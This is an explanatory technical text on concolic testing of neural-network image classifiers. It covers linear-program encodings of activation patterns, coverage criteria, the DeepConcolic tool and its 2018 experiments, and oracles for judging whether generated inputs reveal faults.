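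Euclidean (L2) distance does not fit into a linear program because it involves squares. A quadratic program, which allows squares in the formula to be minimised, could handle it with the same activation pattern. L0 distance, the number of input values changed, would need a yes-or-no variable for every pixel. Sun, Wu and colleagues use a separate optimisation algorithm for it. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), their tool, DeepConcolic, selects the algorithm based on the coverage criterion and distance measure the user specifies.

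L∞ distance allows every pixel to move by d at no more cost than moving one of them. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, this gives a simple formula, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. To raise the neuron's value from u to m, the solver moves each pixel by

d = (m − u) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Suppose a neuron has 784 weights with an average size of 0.05, and its value on the seed is −1. Raising it to 0.02 takes a change of only 1.02/39.2, or about 0.026 per pixel, which is between six and seven of the 255 steps from black to white. A very small change to an image can therefore switch on a neuron that was far from its threshold. The formula gives too small a distance for digits on a black background, where many pixels are already at zero and can't get darker.

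### The new input

Neuron 2 has no hidden layer before it, so the only constraint on the pattern is that u₂ must be positive. Solvers accept "at least" but not "more than", and ReLU's output is still zero when u₂ is zero, so the tester adds a small margin:

x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.02

The seed's values add up to 0.9, and the new ones must add up to at least 1.02. The solver divides the increase of 0.12 equally, because any other split would move one input by more than 0.06.

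| | Seed | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.66, 0.36) |
| u₁ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| u₂ | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| u₃ | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Score A | 0.05 | 0 |
| Score B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Label | A | B |

The seed covers two of the three hidden neurons and the new input covers the third, so neuron coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/3. The two inputs also meet the sign-sign coverage (SSC) requirement for neurons 2 and 3, because both neurons change sign while neuron 1 keeps its sign. The network's label changes too, but whether that is a fault depends on the correct label for the new input.

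The linear program for neuron 2 did not constrain neuron 3 or the label, so both changed only because of the size of the margin. With a margin of 0.005 instead of 0.02, the solver would return (0.6525, 0.3525). Neuron coverage would still be 3/3, but u₃ would be 0.025, the label would still be A, and the pair of tests would not meet the SSC requirement. Two testers who use the same network, seed and criterion can therefore get different labels if they choose different margins.

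A tester who wants SSC should include it in the constraints. The tool then reverses the signs of both neurons in the pair and keeps the signs of the other neurons in the first one's layer. (The printed formula in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* omits this last condition, but the text states it.) The solver would need those signs in any case, because the second neuron's value depends on the whole layer before it. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 must both be on, which gives

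u₃ = u₁ − 5u₂ − 0.25 = 4.75 − 4x₁ − 6x₂

and the tool adds a constraint that this value must be negative, again with a margin. For margins of 0.02, the solver returns (0.66, 0.36) again, this time because the constraints require neuron 3 to switch off.

For neuron boundary coverage (NBC), Sun, Wu and colleagues keep the seed's pattern and add a constraint that requires the neuron's value to pass its bound. Suppose neuron 1 never exceeded 0.5 in training and the tester requires u₁ ≥ 0.52. From the same seed, the solver returns (0.71, 0.19), at a distance of 0.11. Keeping the whole pattern can make the constraints contradictory. If the seed switches a neuron on, the pattern requires u ≥ 0, which rules out every value below a negative lower bound, so the tester needs a seed that leaves the neuron off.

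### Checking the solution on the network

As with ordinary programs, the tool must run the network on the solver's answer before counting the requirement as met. Rounding alone can make a solution fail, since image files often store brightness in 255 steps. With a margin of 0.001, the solver's answer for neuron 2 would be (0.6505, 0.3505), which rounds to 166/255 and 89/255. These add up to 1, so u₂ is 0 and the neuron stays off. With the margin of 0.02, the rounded values are 168/255 and 92/255, and the neuron still switches on.

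This check takes little computation, and so does solving one linear program for a small digit network. Sun, Huang and colleagues solved each such program in under a second. One of their networks had hidden layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47 neurons. The program had 864 variables and 3,294 constraints for a pair of neurons in the first two hidden layers, and 1,046 variables and 3,658 constraints for a pair in the last hidden layer and the output layer.

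The counts match a program with one variable for each of the 784 pixels, one for each hidden neuron up to the first neuron's layer, and two more. Each pixel adds four constraints, two for its permitted range and two for the distance, and each of those hidden neurons adds two. The program therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons before the target, and the tool can leave out all later layers.

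### When the program has no solution

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* describes the linear program as a strong guarantee, able to return a suitable pair of inputs "as long as one exists". This is true only among inputs with the activation pattern that the tool has chosen. Suppose the tester wants to switch on neuron 3 and the seed is (0.3, 0.6). Here u₁ is −0.3 and u₂ is −0.1, so both neurons in the first layer are off. The tool keeps those signs, which sets both outputs to zero, and the program contains

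u₃ = 0 − 5 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

together with u₃ ≥ 0.02. No choice of x₁ and x₂ can satisfy both, so the program is infeasible. Yet (0.6, 0.3) switches neuron 3 on. The solver has proved that the target is out of reach while both first-layer neurons stay off, and a tester who recorded the requirement as impossible would be wrong.

A gradient search would have trouble with this seed too. While neurons 1 and 2 are off, small changes to the input have no effect on u₃, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. The linear program at least shows that more searching within the same pattern is pointless.

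A different pattern solves the problem. If the tool requires neuron 1 to be on and keeps neuron 2 off, u₃ becomes x₁ − x₂ − 0.25, and the closest input to (0.3, 0.6) that raises it to 0.02 is (0.585, 0.315). The tool can also reach this input in two stages, by first switching on neuron 1, which gives (0.46, 0.44), and then using that input as the seed for neuron 3. The final input is 0.285 away from the original seed, almost five times as far as in the first example. An input that far away may well have a different correct answer, so meeting the requirement does not guarantee a useful test.

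The same restriction applies to SSC. Its definition doesn't constrain neurons in layers before the pair, but the tool keeps their signs fixed too. It can therefore fail to cover a pair of neurons that two quite different inputs would cover.

*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error an under-approximation, meaning that the program excludes behaviour the network can produce. The opposite error is an over-approximation, where the program allows behaviour the network cannot produce. The paper's printed constraints for ReLU are an over-approximation, because they require v to be at least u and at least zero but set no upper limit. For the seed (0.3, 0.6), those constraints would let the solver leave the input unchanged and set neuron 1's output to 0.27. The program would then give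 u₃ = 0.02 at a distance of zero, although neuron 3 is off when the network runs on that input. Running the network once reveals this error, but it does not reveal solutions that an under-approximation has excluded.

Huang and colleagues think established attack algorithms are sufficient for simple criteria such as neuron coverage, and that linear programs can be useful in more complex cases. The example supports this view, because switching on one neuron is a single condition that a gradient search can often meet, while an SSC requirement also restricts the signs of all the other neurons in a layer. A linear program handles all these conditions together if the seed's pattern in the earlier layers allows a solution.

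### Why not try every pattern?

A tester could avoid missing solutions by running one linear program for each activation pattern. The small network has three hidden neurons, so it has at most 2³ = 8 patterns. Only six occur, because neuron 3 is never on while neuron 1 is off. Solving six small programs would take very little time.

Solving a program for every pattern is impractical for larger networks, because n hidden neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. To switch on a neuron in the second hidden layer, the tool needs to consider only the first layer's patterns, but 100 neurons in that layer can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At half a second per program, solving them all would take more than 10²² years.

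A network with few inputs can produce only a limited number of patterns. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, each with its own pattern. That gives at most 4 patterns for two neurons and 5,051 for a hundred. Image networks have many more inputs, and with 784 of them a hundred neurons can in principle produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Some of these may require brightness values outside the permitted range, but the tester would need to solve more linear programs to find out which.

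A tester could instead try only the patterns closest to the seed's. With 100 neurons in the first layer, 100 patterns differ from the seed's in one neuron and 4,950 differ in two. At half a second each, trying all 5,050 would take about 42 minutes for one requirement, which is reasonable for a few important neurons but not for thousands. Verifiers can have the solver search over the signs instead of fixing them in advance, but in the worst case that search also grows exponentially.

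### Convolution and max-pooling

Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image and many neurons share the same weights. These layers need no new kind of constraint, because each neuron still computes a weighted sum. The equation for u applies unchanged, with a weight of zero for every pixel outside the patch.

In one of Berthier and colleagues' digit networks, the first convolutional layer has eight filters, each applied to patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and produces 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 neuron values. Each filter has nine weights and one bias, so training sets only 80 numbers for this layer. But the linear program needs a separate equation for each of the 5,408 neurons, because every neuron can have a different sign. Each equation contains only nine weights, so there are 48,672 in all, compared with about 4.2 million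 for a fully connected layer of the same size. Convolution therefore makes the program longer but keeps most of its coefficients at zero, which solvers can exploit.

Max-pooling is harder to encode. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest value in a small group, and the largest value can come from a different member of the group when the input changes. Berthier and colleagues treat this much as the method treats ReLU, by requiring the same member to remain the largest. Suppose the seed gives a group the values 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. The tool then adds

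p = v₂, v₂ ≥ v₁, v₂ ≥ v₃ and v₂ ≥ v₄

where p is the output of the max-pooling neuron. These constraints are linear, and they describe the layer correctly as long as the second value stays the largest. They exclude every input for which another value would overtake it, even if that input keeps all the ReLU signs and meets the requirement. If several values are tied for largest on the seed, Berthier and colleagues' constraints also require them to remain equal.

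Any of the four inputs to a max-pooling neuron with a group of four can be the largest. Their second digit network has 1,352 such neurons, so the tool must fix which input is largest in each one, in addition to fixing the signs of the ReLU neurons. These extra constraints can make a requirement infeasible even if it is easy to meet in a network without max-pooling.

Flattening layers, which rearrange values into a single list, need only equations that copy each value to its new position. Dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, pass values on unchanged afterwards. Smooth activation functions are harder to encode. The sigmoid, for example, is curved throughout its range, so fixing the signs of its inputs does not make the network linear. Testing such networks requires an approximation or a different search method.

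Berthier and colleagues targeted hidden features, which are weighted sums of a layer's neuron values, instead of single neurons. Each target is an interval for one feature. Because the feature is a linear formula, the target can be added to the program with two inequalities. When the tool ran the network on the solutions, the feature's value often fell outside the interval. Requiring the other features to keep the seed's values generally brought the new inputs closer to their targets in a network without max-pooling, but made barely any difference in a network with it. Berthier and colleagues attribute this difference to max-pooling. However, they compared only two small digit networks, which also differ in the number of weights, so the result is weak evidence about how much max-pooling reduces precision in larger classifiers.

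## Running the full concolic loop, and what it found

Solving one linear program turns one existing test and one requirement into one new input. A network with thousands of neurons has thousands of unmet requirements, and the search for each could start from any test in the suite. A tool therefore needs rules for what to solve next and when to give up. Sun and colleagues set out such rules in their 2018 paper on concolic testing and built them into DeepConcolic.

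### The loop

The tester supplies a network, a seed, a list of coverage requirements and a ranking rule. The tool then works as follows:

```
tests  = {seed}
open   = all coverage requirements
failed = {}

repeat:
    run the network on the tests
    remove from open every requirement the tests meet
    if open is empty: return tests and failed
    (t, r) = highest-ranked pair of a test and an open requirement
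    x = solve for an input near t that meets r
    if x exists and is valid: add x to tests
    else if the budget for r is spent: move r from open to failed
```

This differs from the printed pseudocode in two ways. The printed main loop uses a set S that the paper never defines, though the accompanying text shows that S should be the set of failed requirements. The printed ranking step still considers requirements that the search has given up on, so it could keep choosing the same one.

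An input is valid if it is close enough to one whose label is known. An oracle is used to detect adversarial examples only in the finished suite, so wrong labels don't affect the search. In the published version of the paper, Sun and colleagues contrast this with DeepXplore and similar tools, which make wrong or conflicting outputs part of the goal. The separation makes it easy to use another oracle, but the search isn't designed to find errors.

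A failed attempt leaves the suite unchanged, so unless something varies between attempts, the ranking would return the same pair and the solver would return the same answer. The 2021 version of the tool, which *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* documents, varies the minimum distance between the new input and the old one, drawing it at random each time it builds a linear program. The distances it reports can therefore be larger than the smallest change that would have met the requirement.

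### Which requirement comes next

The ranking uses the neuron values from the concrete runs. For neuron coverage (NC), the tool looks at every neuron that no test has switched on and finds the test on which its value u, before ReLU, comes closest to zero. It then picks the neuron and test with the highest value of

c · u

where c is a scaling factor for the neuron's layer.

The factor is necessary because values in different layers can differ greatly in size. Sun and colleagues give the example of a layer whose lowest value is −10, followed by one whose lowest value is −100. A neuron at −1 in the first layer has a higher value than a neuron at −2 in the second, but it is further from switching on relative to its layer. With factors of 1/10 and 1/100, the two score −0.1 and −0.02, so the tool chooses the neuron at −2. In practice, the tool estimates the factors from a large sample of inputs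 so that average values are about the same size in all layers.

The other criteria have similar rules:

| Criterion | The tool picks the highest value of | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | c · u | The neuron closest to switching on |
| Sign-sign coverage | −c · \|u\| | For a given decision neuron, the condition neuron closest to changing sign |
| Neuron boundary coverage | c · (u − high) or c · (low − u) | The neuron closest to passing one of its bounds |

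For sign-sign coverage (SSC), the rule does not account for how far the decision neuron is from changing sign. The new input must change that sign too, so the highest-ranked pair may be hard to cover.

All of these rules measure distance in neuron values, while the solver minimises the change to the input, so the neuron ranked closest may not be the one that needs the smallest input change. Suppose one neuron in the first hidden layer needs to rise by 1 and the absolute values of its weights add up to 40. Under L∞ distance, this takes a change of 0.025 per pixel. Another neuron in that layer needs to rise by only 0.2, but the absolute values of its weights add up to 4, so it takes 0.05 per pixel. The rules rank the second neuron first, even though it requires twice the change to the image.

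Sun and colleagues present the rules as heuristics that worked well in their experiments and note that alternatives exist. They did not compare the rules with choosing pairs at random, so the experiments don't show how much the ranking contributes.

### A run on three neurons

The invented network from the previous section, with u₁ = x₁ − x₂, u₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and u₃ = ReLU(u₁) − 5·ReLU(u₂) − 0.25, shows how the order of requirements can affect the result. Over all possible inputs, the values in the first layer have an average size of about 0.33, and u₃ has an average size of about 1. The layer factors are therefore 3 and 1. The seed (0.3, 0.6) switches on none of the three neurons. With a margin of 0.02, the loop runs like this:

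| Round | Neuron with the highest score | Score | Starting test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.25 | (0.3, 0.6) | No solution, so neuron 3 goes to the failed set |
| 2 | 2 | −0.3 | (0.3, 0.6) | New test (0.36, 0.66) |
| 3 | 1 | −0.9 | (0.3, 0.6) | New test (0.46, 0.44) |

The loop now stops with two of three neurons covered. The tool stopped trying to cover neuron 3 too early. As before, neuron 3 cannot switch on while neuron 1 is off, but the test from round 3 would be a suitable seed for it.

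A tester can avoid this by returning failed requirements to the open list whenever the suite gains a test. This takes extra time, because many of them will fail again. Retrying them all once at the end takes less solver time.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

For L0 distance, the number of pixels changed, DeepConcolic replaces the linear program with a global optimisation algorithm. The algorithm searches for changes to a few pixels that satisfy a requirement such as "neuron 7 is on".

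An exhaustive search would soon become impossible. A digit image has 784 pixels, each with 255 other possible shades, so there are about 200,000 ways to change one pixel and about 20 billion ways to change two. The algorithm must therefore concentrate on promising pixels. Sun and colleagues refer to a separate paper for the details.

The neuron coverage goal does not constrain the other neurons, so the search can move to a different activation pattern in the earlier layers, which the linear program cannot do. The SSC goal also requires all the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer to keep their signs. This required so much computation that the researchers left SSC with L0 distance out of their results.

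Sun and colleagues count these optimisation algorithms as symbolic analysis because, like constraint solvers, the algorithms work on a set of possible inputs in a single run. This is a loose use of the term, because an optimiser tries inputs and keeps the better ones instead of solving formulas.

### Lipschitz coverage

DeepConcolic can also look for places where a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. A network N is Lipschitz continuous with constant c if, for every two inputs x₁ and x₂,

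‖N(x₁) − N(x₂)‖ ≤ c · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where N(x) is the list of output values and ‖ ‖ is a distance such as L∞. The constant limits how steeply the outputs can change.

In the network that compares the top and bottom halves of a picture, the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.1 apart, and their outputs, (0, 0) and (0.2, 0), are 0.2 apart. The ratio is 2, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 2. No pair of inputs has a higher ratio, because each output value changes by at most the sum of the changes to the two input values.

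Lipschitz coverage divides the inputs into regions, which may overlap, and sets one requirement for each region X: there must be two inputs in X such that

‖N(x₁) − N(x₂)‖ − c · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ > 0

A pair of inputs that meets the requirement therefore shows that c is too small to be a Lipschitz constant for that region. If c is large enough, no pair can meet the requirement, so full coverage is usually impossible, and low coverage can be a good sign about the network.

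The paper's printed definition uses the values of the input layer where N(x) appears above. This must be a mistake, because the two distances would then be the same and the ratio would be 1 for every pair. The experiments found ratios above 10, so they must have measured something else.

### The staged search for a steep pair

To meet a Lipschitz requirement, the tool has to find a pair of inputs. Sun and colleagues simplify the search by changing one input at a time. They start from an image t₀ in the region and let each input differ from t₀ by at most Δ.

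In stage one, the tool keeps t₀ fixed and searches within distance Δ of it for an input t₁ whose output is as far as possible from that of t₀. The ratio for this pair is at least the output distance divided by Δ, so increasing the output distance raises the ratio's guaranteed minimum. After each step, the tool checks the actual ratio and stops if it exceeds c.

If stage one fails, stage two keeps the best t₁ fixed and searches for a t₂ near t₀ whose output is as far as possible from that of t₁. This can help if the network is steep somewhere near t₀ but not at t₀ itself. The tool then fixes t₂, searches for a new input to pair with it, and repeats this until it stops making progress.

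Each stage uses compass search, which needs no gradients. In its basic form, it raises and lowers each input value by a fixed step, keeps any change that brings it closer to the goal, and shortens the step when no change helps. In the example above, with t₀ = (0.5, 0.5) and a step of 0.1, it would move to (0.6, 0.5) and then to (0.6, 0.4), where the ratio is 2. A digit image has 784 pixels, so trying both directions for every pixel takes up to 1,568 runs of the network.

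The search can get stuck at a point where no single step leads to a steeper pair. If the search fails to exceed c, the tester learns the steepest pair the search found, but a steeper one may exist.

### Coverage in the 2018 experiments

Sun and colleagues tested two image classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, each with four convolutional layers. The digit network also had two fully connected hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the photograph network had one of 512 neurons. They limited each run to 12 hours and averaged the coverage results over at least ten runs.

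They compared DeepConcolic with their own runs of DeepXplore, starting from one randomly chosen image. DeepXplore ran in three modes: changing the lighting, covering part of the picture with a rectangle, and blacking out single pixels.

| Tool and setting | NC, MNIST | NC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L∞ | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
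| DeepXplore, rectangle | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage than DeepXplore in every case, though on CIFAR-10 its L∞ result was less than two percentage points above DeepXplore's best. DeepConcolic was also much slower than DeepXplore, which finished in seconds.

The comparison favours DeepConcolic in other ways too. DeepXplore ran with a weight of 1 on its disagreement term and 0.1 on its coverage term, so coverage was only a secondary aim. It also had just one seed, whereas Pei and colleagues had used nine on their own, smaller digit networks. The table is good evidence that DeepConcolic can reach high NC from a single image. Finding out which tool is more efficient would require giving both the same amount of time and letting DeepXplore use more seeds.

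High NC also doesn't require the tool to solve for every neuron separately. The digit network has about 51,000 ReLU neurons if its convolutions use no padding, but one test can switch on many neurons. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* includes a run on a network that classifies pictures of clothes and has 26,916 ReLU neurons. One picture switched on 9,822 of them. DeepConcolic then generated 92 tests with L0 distance, each aimed at one neuron, and the total rose to 15,326, an average of about 60 new neurons per test.

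Results for the stricter criteria are less complete. For SSC and neuron boundary coverage (NBC), Sun and colleagues started from 1,000 images and tested only a subset of the neurons, and they still describe NBC coverage as limited. Both networks are also much smaller than the large photograph classifiers of the time, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the method scales.

### Adversarial examples in the 2018 experiments

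Sun and colleagues then checked the generated suites for adversarial examples. They accepted changes of up to 0.3 in L∞ distance, about 76 of the 255 steps from black to white, or up to 100 changed pixels in L0 distance.

| Criterion | MNIST, L∞ | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 13.93% | 0.53% | 0.79% | 5.59% |
| SSC | 0.02% | left out | 0.36% | left out |
| NBC | 0.20% | 0.09% | 7.71% | 4.13% |

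The paper labels these figures only "adversary %", which probably means the share of generated tests that were adversarial. On that reading, 13.93% is about one test in seven and 0.02% is one in 5,000. The figures don't measure how often a network makes errors in use, because the tool constructed the inputs to raise coverage.

The shares also count tests that may be near-copies of one another. In an NC run, every test descends from a single seed, so ten runs cover only about ten original images. A seed that the network only just classifies correctly could produce many adversarial examples that all expose the same weakness. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* gives an example run of TestRNN, a related tool for networks that process sequences, in which 1,606 of 10,000 tests were adversarial, but the tool counted only 51 of them as unique.

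No criterion was consistently best. With L∞ distance, NC produced the highest share on MNIST and NBC on CIFAR-10. Switching from L∞ to L0 cut NC's share on MNIST by a factor of about 26 but raised it sevenfold on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria under several distance measures. The criteria also had different starting images and sets of neurons, so the table is a poor basis for choosing between them.

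Some adversarial examples differed from the original by the smallest possible amount, either one brightness step (1/255) or a single pixel. The method can therefore find very small changes, but these figures are minimums over all the tests, and an image near the border between two labels needs only a tiny change to cross it.

The most important missing comparison is with standard gradient attacks, which search directly for a change of label. The experiments show that concolic testing finds adversarial examples, but without that comparison they give no reason to prefer it for that purpose. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* describes the gradient-based search engines that the team later added to DeepConcolic as more likely to produce adversarial examples.

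### Steep pairs against random pairs

For Lipschitz coverage, Sun and colleagues used two more networks, with 50 MNIST images and 50 CIFAR-10 images, each defining one region. They tested values of c from 0.01 to 20 in steps of 0.01 and compared the staged search with up to a million random pairs per region.

For one MNIST image, the steepest of the million random pairs had a ratio of 3.23, and most had ratios below 2. The staged search found ratios of up to 10.38 for the same image, mostly between 3.5 and 10. A pair with a ratio of 10.38 refutes more than a thousand of the 2,000 values of c at once. The search also clearly outperformed random pairs over the full sets of 50 images.

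Random pairs are a weak baseline in high dimensions. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and all the weights have the same size w. If every pixel moves by d in the most effective direction, the output changes by 784wd. If each pixel moves by d in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the output typically changes by about √784 × wd, or 28wd. Almost any search that keeps improvements should therefore beat random pairs by a wide margin. A gradient search, which estimates the most effective direction at once, would have been a harder test.

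Sun and colleagues suggest that a network with a large Lipschitz constant is more vulnerable to adversarial changes. This is reasonable for networks whose outputs have the same scale, but the constant alone can mislead. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by ten would make the scores and the constant ten times as large without changing any input's label. Testers should therefore compare the constant with the gap between the two highest scores.

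### Settings for a run

By 2021, a tester could run DeepConcolic with one command that named a dataset, a trained network, a criterion, a distance measure and an output folder. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* describes the other main settings:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `--init` | Number of starting tests | 1 |
| `--norm-factor` | Largest distance at which a new input counts as plausible | 1/4 |
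| `--lb-hard` | Minimum distance in the linear program | 1/255 for images, otherwise 1/100 |
| `--lb-noise` | Random amount added to that minimum | up to 1/10 |
| `--layers` | Layers whose coverage the tool measures | chosen automatically |
| `--save-all-tests` | Whether to save every test | saves only adversarial ones |

Testers should name the layers, because the automatic choice can be ambiguous. They should also save all the tests, because the adversarial ones alone are not enough to check the coverage figure later. Fixing the random seed makes runs easier to repeat, although the linear-programming solver can still introduce differences.

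The choice of solver greatly affects the running time. The free solver that comes with the tool writes each problem to a file and starts a separate process to solve it. It took up to 15 minutes to run ten rounds of NC with L∞ distance on just the first layer of the clothes network. The L0 search completed 100 rounds on three layers in under a minute. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* recommends a commercial solver such as CPLEX or Gurobi for deeper layers.

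Even CPLEX was slow for SSC. The linear programs typically had more than 100,000 constraints. Ten rounds took up to 15 minutes, produced three tests, and raised coverage from zero to 0.00345%. At that rate, full coverage would take around 300 days. The starting figure of zero is too low because the tool does not count pairs that the 100 starting images may already have covered.

A run with a gradient-based engine gave 1.37% after ten rounds and about 12 minutes. But that run allowed the signs of a tenth of the condition neurons to change at once, while strict SSC allows only one. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and labeling both just "SSC" would hide this.

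### Signs that a run has failed

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* includes several sample runs that went wrong in instructive ways. Most involve a network that recognises activities such as walking or sitting from a smartphone's motion sensors.

**Coverage is close to 100% from the start.** A single random input gave this network an NC of 99.4%. The tool read the hidden neurons' values after ReLU, which leaves none of them negative, so it counted every hidden neuron as on. With L0 distance, three more tests raised coverage to a meaningless 100%. Testers can catch this problem by measuring the coverage of one ordinary input before they start. For the clothes network, one picture gave about 36%.

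With L∞ distance, the loop produced no tests for the same network in 100 rounds because every linear program was infeasible. This shows that no input near the seed can switch on the target neuron under the seed's activation pattern, but the tutorial concludes that no nearby input can do so at all. Starting from other seeds may produce tests.

**The tool runs out of starting points.** Two other runs used a criterion that requires tests in every interval of every hidden feature. Hidden features, introduced by Berthier and colleagues, are weighted sums of neuron values. With one starting input and L0 distance, the run stopped after 30 rounds with no new tests and coverage still at 33%. With 100 starting inputs and up to 1,000 rounds, the tool generated 111 tests and coverage rose from 40% to 89%.

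The number of generated tests is a poor measure of progress. With the same criterion, 100 starting inputs and L∞ distance, the tool generated 74 tests in 100 rounds, but coverage stayed at 40%. Approximations in the linear program can produce inputs that miss their targets. The tool keeps these inputs because they tend to be closer to the target than the tests they came from, so they may be better starting points.

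### What became of the tool

The developers presented DeepConcolic at a software engineering conference in May 2019. The abstract of the demonstration, *DeepConcolic* (2019), describes the tool as rigorous enough for testing and debugging networks in safety-related applications, and as the first testing tool that let users investigate particular parts of a network. The 2018 results weakly support the claim about safety because they cover two small image classifiers and only part of the stricter criteria.

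By March 2021, DeepConcolic was part of an open-source collection that also included TestRNN and two other tools, one for planting and detecting hidden rules in decision trees and one for finding changes that fool a classifier on a whole set of images. DeepConcolic had gained the hidden-feature criteria, the gradient-based engines and an experimental fuzzer, which changes inputs at random. The team wanted to alternate fuzzing with symbolic search but had not yet done so. The tool still worked only on feedforward classifiers, so it could not test a network that predicts a number, such as a steering angle.

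The tutorial says most of the tools in the collection were originally for academic experiments. It recommends running them in a sandbox, because unexpected use could, in the worst case, delete whole directories. Its installation instructions call for Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023. Anyone repeating the experiments now will need to run old software in an isolated environment or update the code first.

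## Deciding whether a generated input reveals a fault

A generated input comes without a label. If a tool alters a picture of a 4 and the network classifies it as a 9, the network may have made a mistake. But the change may also have turned the picture into a 9, or into something that isn't a digit, and in either case the classification reveals no fault.

### DeepConcolic's two checks

Sun and colleagues use distance in place of the missing label. Let O be a set of inputs whose labels are known, such as the training set. A new input t′ is valid if O contains some input t with

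‖t − t′‖ ≤ b

where the tester chooses the limit b. A valid input then passes the robustness oracle if the network gives it the same label as it gives the closest input in O.

In the two-input network used earlier, the seed (0.6, 0.3) has label A, and the solver's new input (0.66, 0.36) has label B. Their L∞ distance is 0.06. Suppose the seed is the only input in O. With b = 0.1, the new input is valid and fails the oracle, so it counts as an adversarial example. With b = 0.05, the new input is invalid and the tool discards it. No valid input can switch on neuron 2 at this bound, because that requires changing the seed by more than 0.05.

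The result also depends on what else is in O. Suppose O also contains (0.7, 0.4), which the network labels B. This input is only 0.04 from the new one, so the oracle compares the new input with it and the test passes. If the right label for both is A, the network is wrong on both inputs and the oracle misses the fault. Conversely, if the network misclassifies the reference input but gets the new one right, the oracle wrongly reports a failure. Testers can avoid both errors by comparing the network's answer with the reference input's known label.

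### When closeness misleads

Even with that correction, the method assumes that close inputs have the same right answer. Consider the task of deciding which half of a picture is brighter:

| Original | Changed input | L∞ distance | Right answer | Valid with b = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.50) | 0.01 | changes from top to bottom | yes |
| (0.60, 0.30) | (0.80, 0.50) | 0.20 | stays top | no |

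A perfect network would fail the oracle on the first pair. The second pair is an ordinary brightness shift, which the check rejects.

Distance is also an unreliable guide to whether an image keeps its label. A stroke ten pixels long and three wide changes only 30 pixels, but it can turn a 1 into a 7. Sun and colleagues allowed up to 100 pixels to change. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel leaves it readable, yet the L∞ distance can be close to 1, because some pixels at the edge of a stroke turn from white to black.

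How much an image can change before its content becomes unrecognizable also depends on its contrast. If no pixel changes by more than 0.3, a white digit on a black background stays visible, since white pixels remain at 0.7 or above and black ones at 0.3 or below. But if a house number is only 0.1 brighter than the wall behind it, changing each pixel by 0.05 can erase it.

Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to label generated tests in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. One of the tools, DLFuzz, adds slight noise to a picture until the network's answer changes. Of its recognisable tests, 99% still showed the original digit on MNIST, but only 50% did on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The noise may not explain all of that loss, because many SVHN pictures are blurry or include part of a neighbouring digit.

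### Choosing the distance limit

If b is too large, the tool reports failures on inputs whose correct answer has changed, so it overstates the share of adversarial examples. At b = 0.5, for example, a plain grey square is a valid test for every digit, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. If b is too small, the tool discards tests that would have revealed real faults, and some coverage requirements become impossible to meet.

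In the brightness task, a change of 0.01 can matter and one of 0.2 may not, so no value of b avoids both problems. For images, a tester can ask people to label a sample of tests at several distances and choose the largest b at which nearly all keep their original label. Sun and colleagues report no such check for their limits of 0.3 and 100 pixels, so their figure of 13.93% adversarial tests on MNIST depends on an untested assumption that the generated images keep their original labels.

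### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to give the same input to several networks. If the input has exactly one right label and two networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to supply the label. DeepXplore uses this differential oracle in its search.

The method misses every error that all the networks share. Suppose three networks each misclassify 1% of inputs. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on one input in a million. If half of each network's errors were on inputs that all three misclassify, they would all be wrong on one input in 200. Shared errors are likely because testers usually train the networks on the same data, including the same wrong labels and misleading backgrounds.

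A disagreement also doesn't show which network is faulty, and the majority can be wrong. When Sun and colleagues ran DeepXplore, they combined their own network with two that came with the tool, so some disagreements may have revealed faults only in those two.

Disagreement between two networks is easier to interpret when one is the standard for the other. TensorFuzz, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) mention in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, looks for differences between a network and its quantised version, a copy that stores numbers less precisely. The copy is supposed to behave like the original, so any difference is a defect in the copy, whatever the right label is.

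### Changes that should not affect the answer

A metamorphic relation describes whether and how the correct answer should change when the input changes in a known way. Usually the answer should stay the same. The robustness oracle is a simple case that requires the same answer after any change smaller than b. Testers can write more specific relations, including some for large changes such as a brightness shift.

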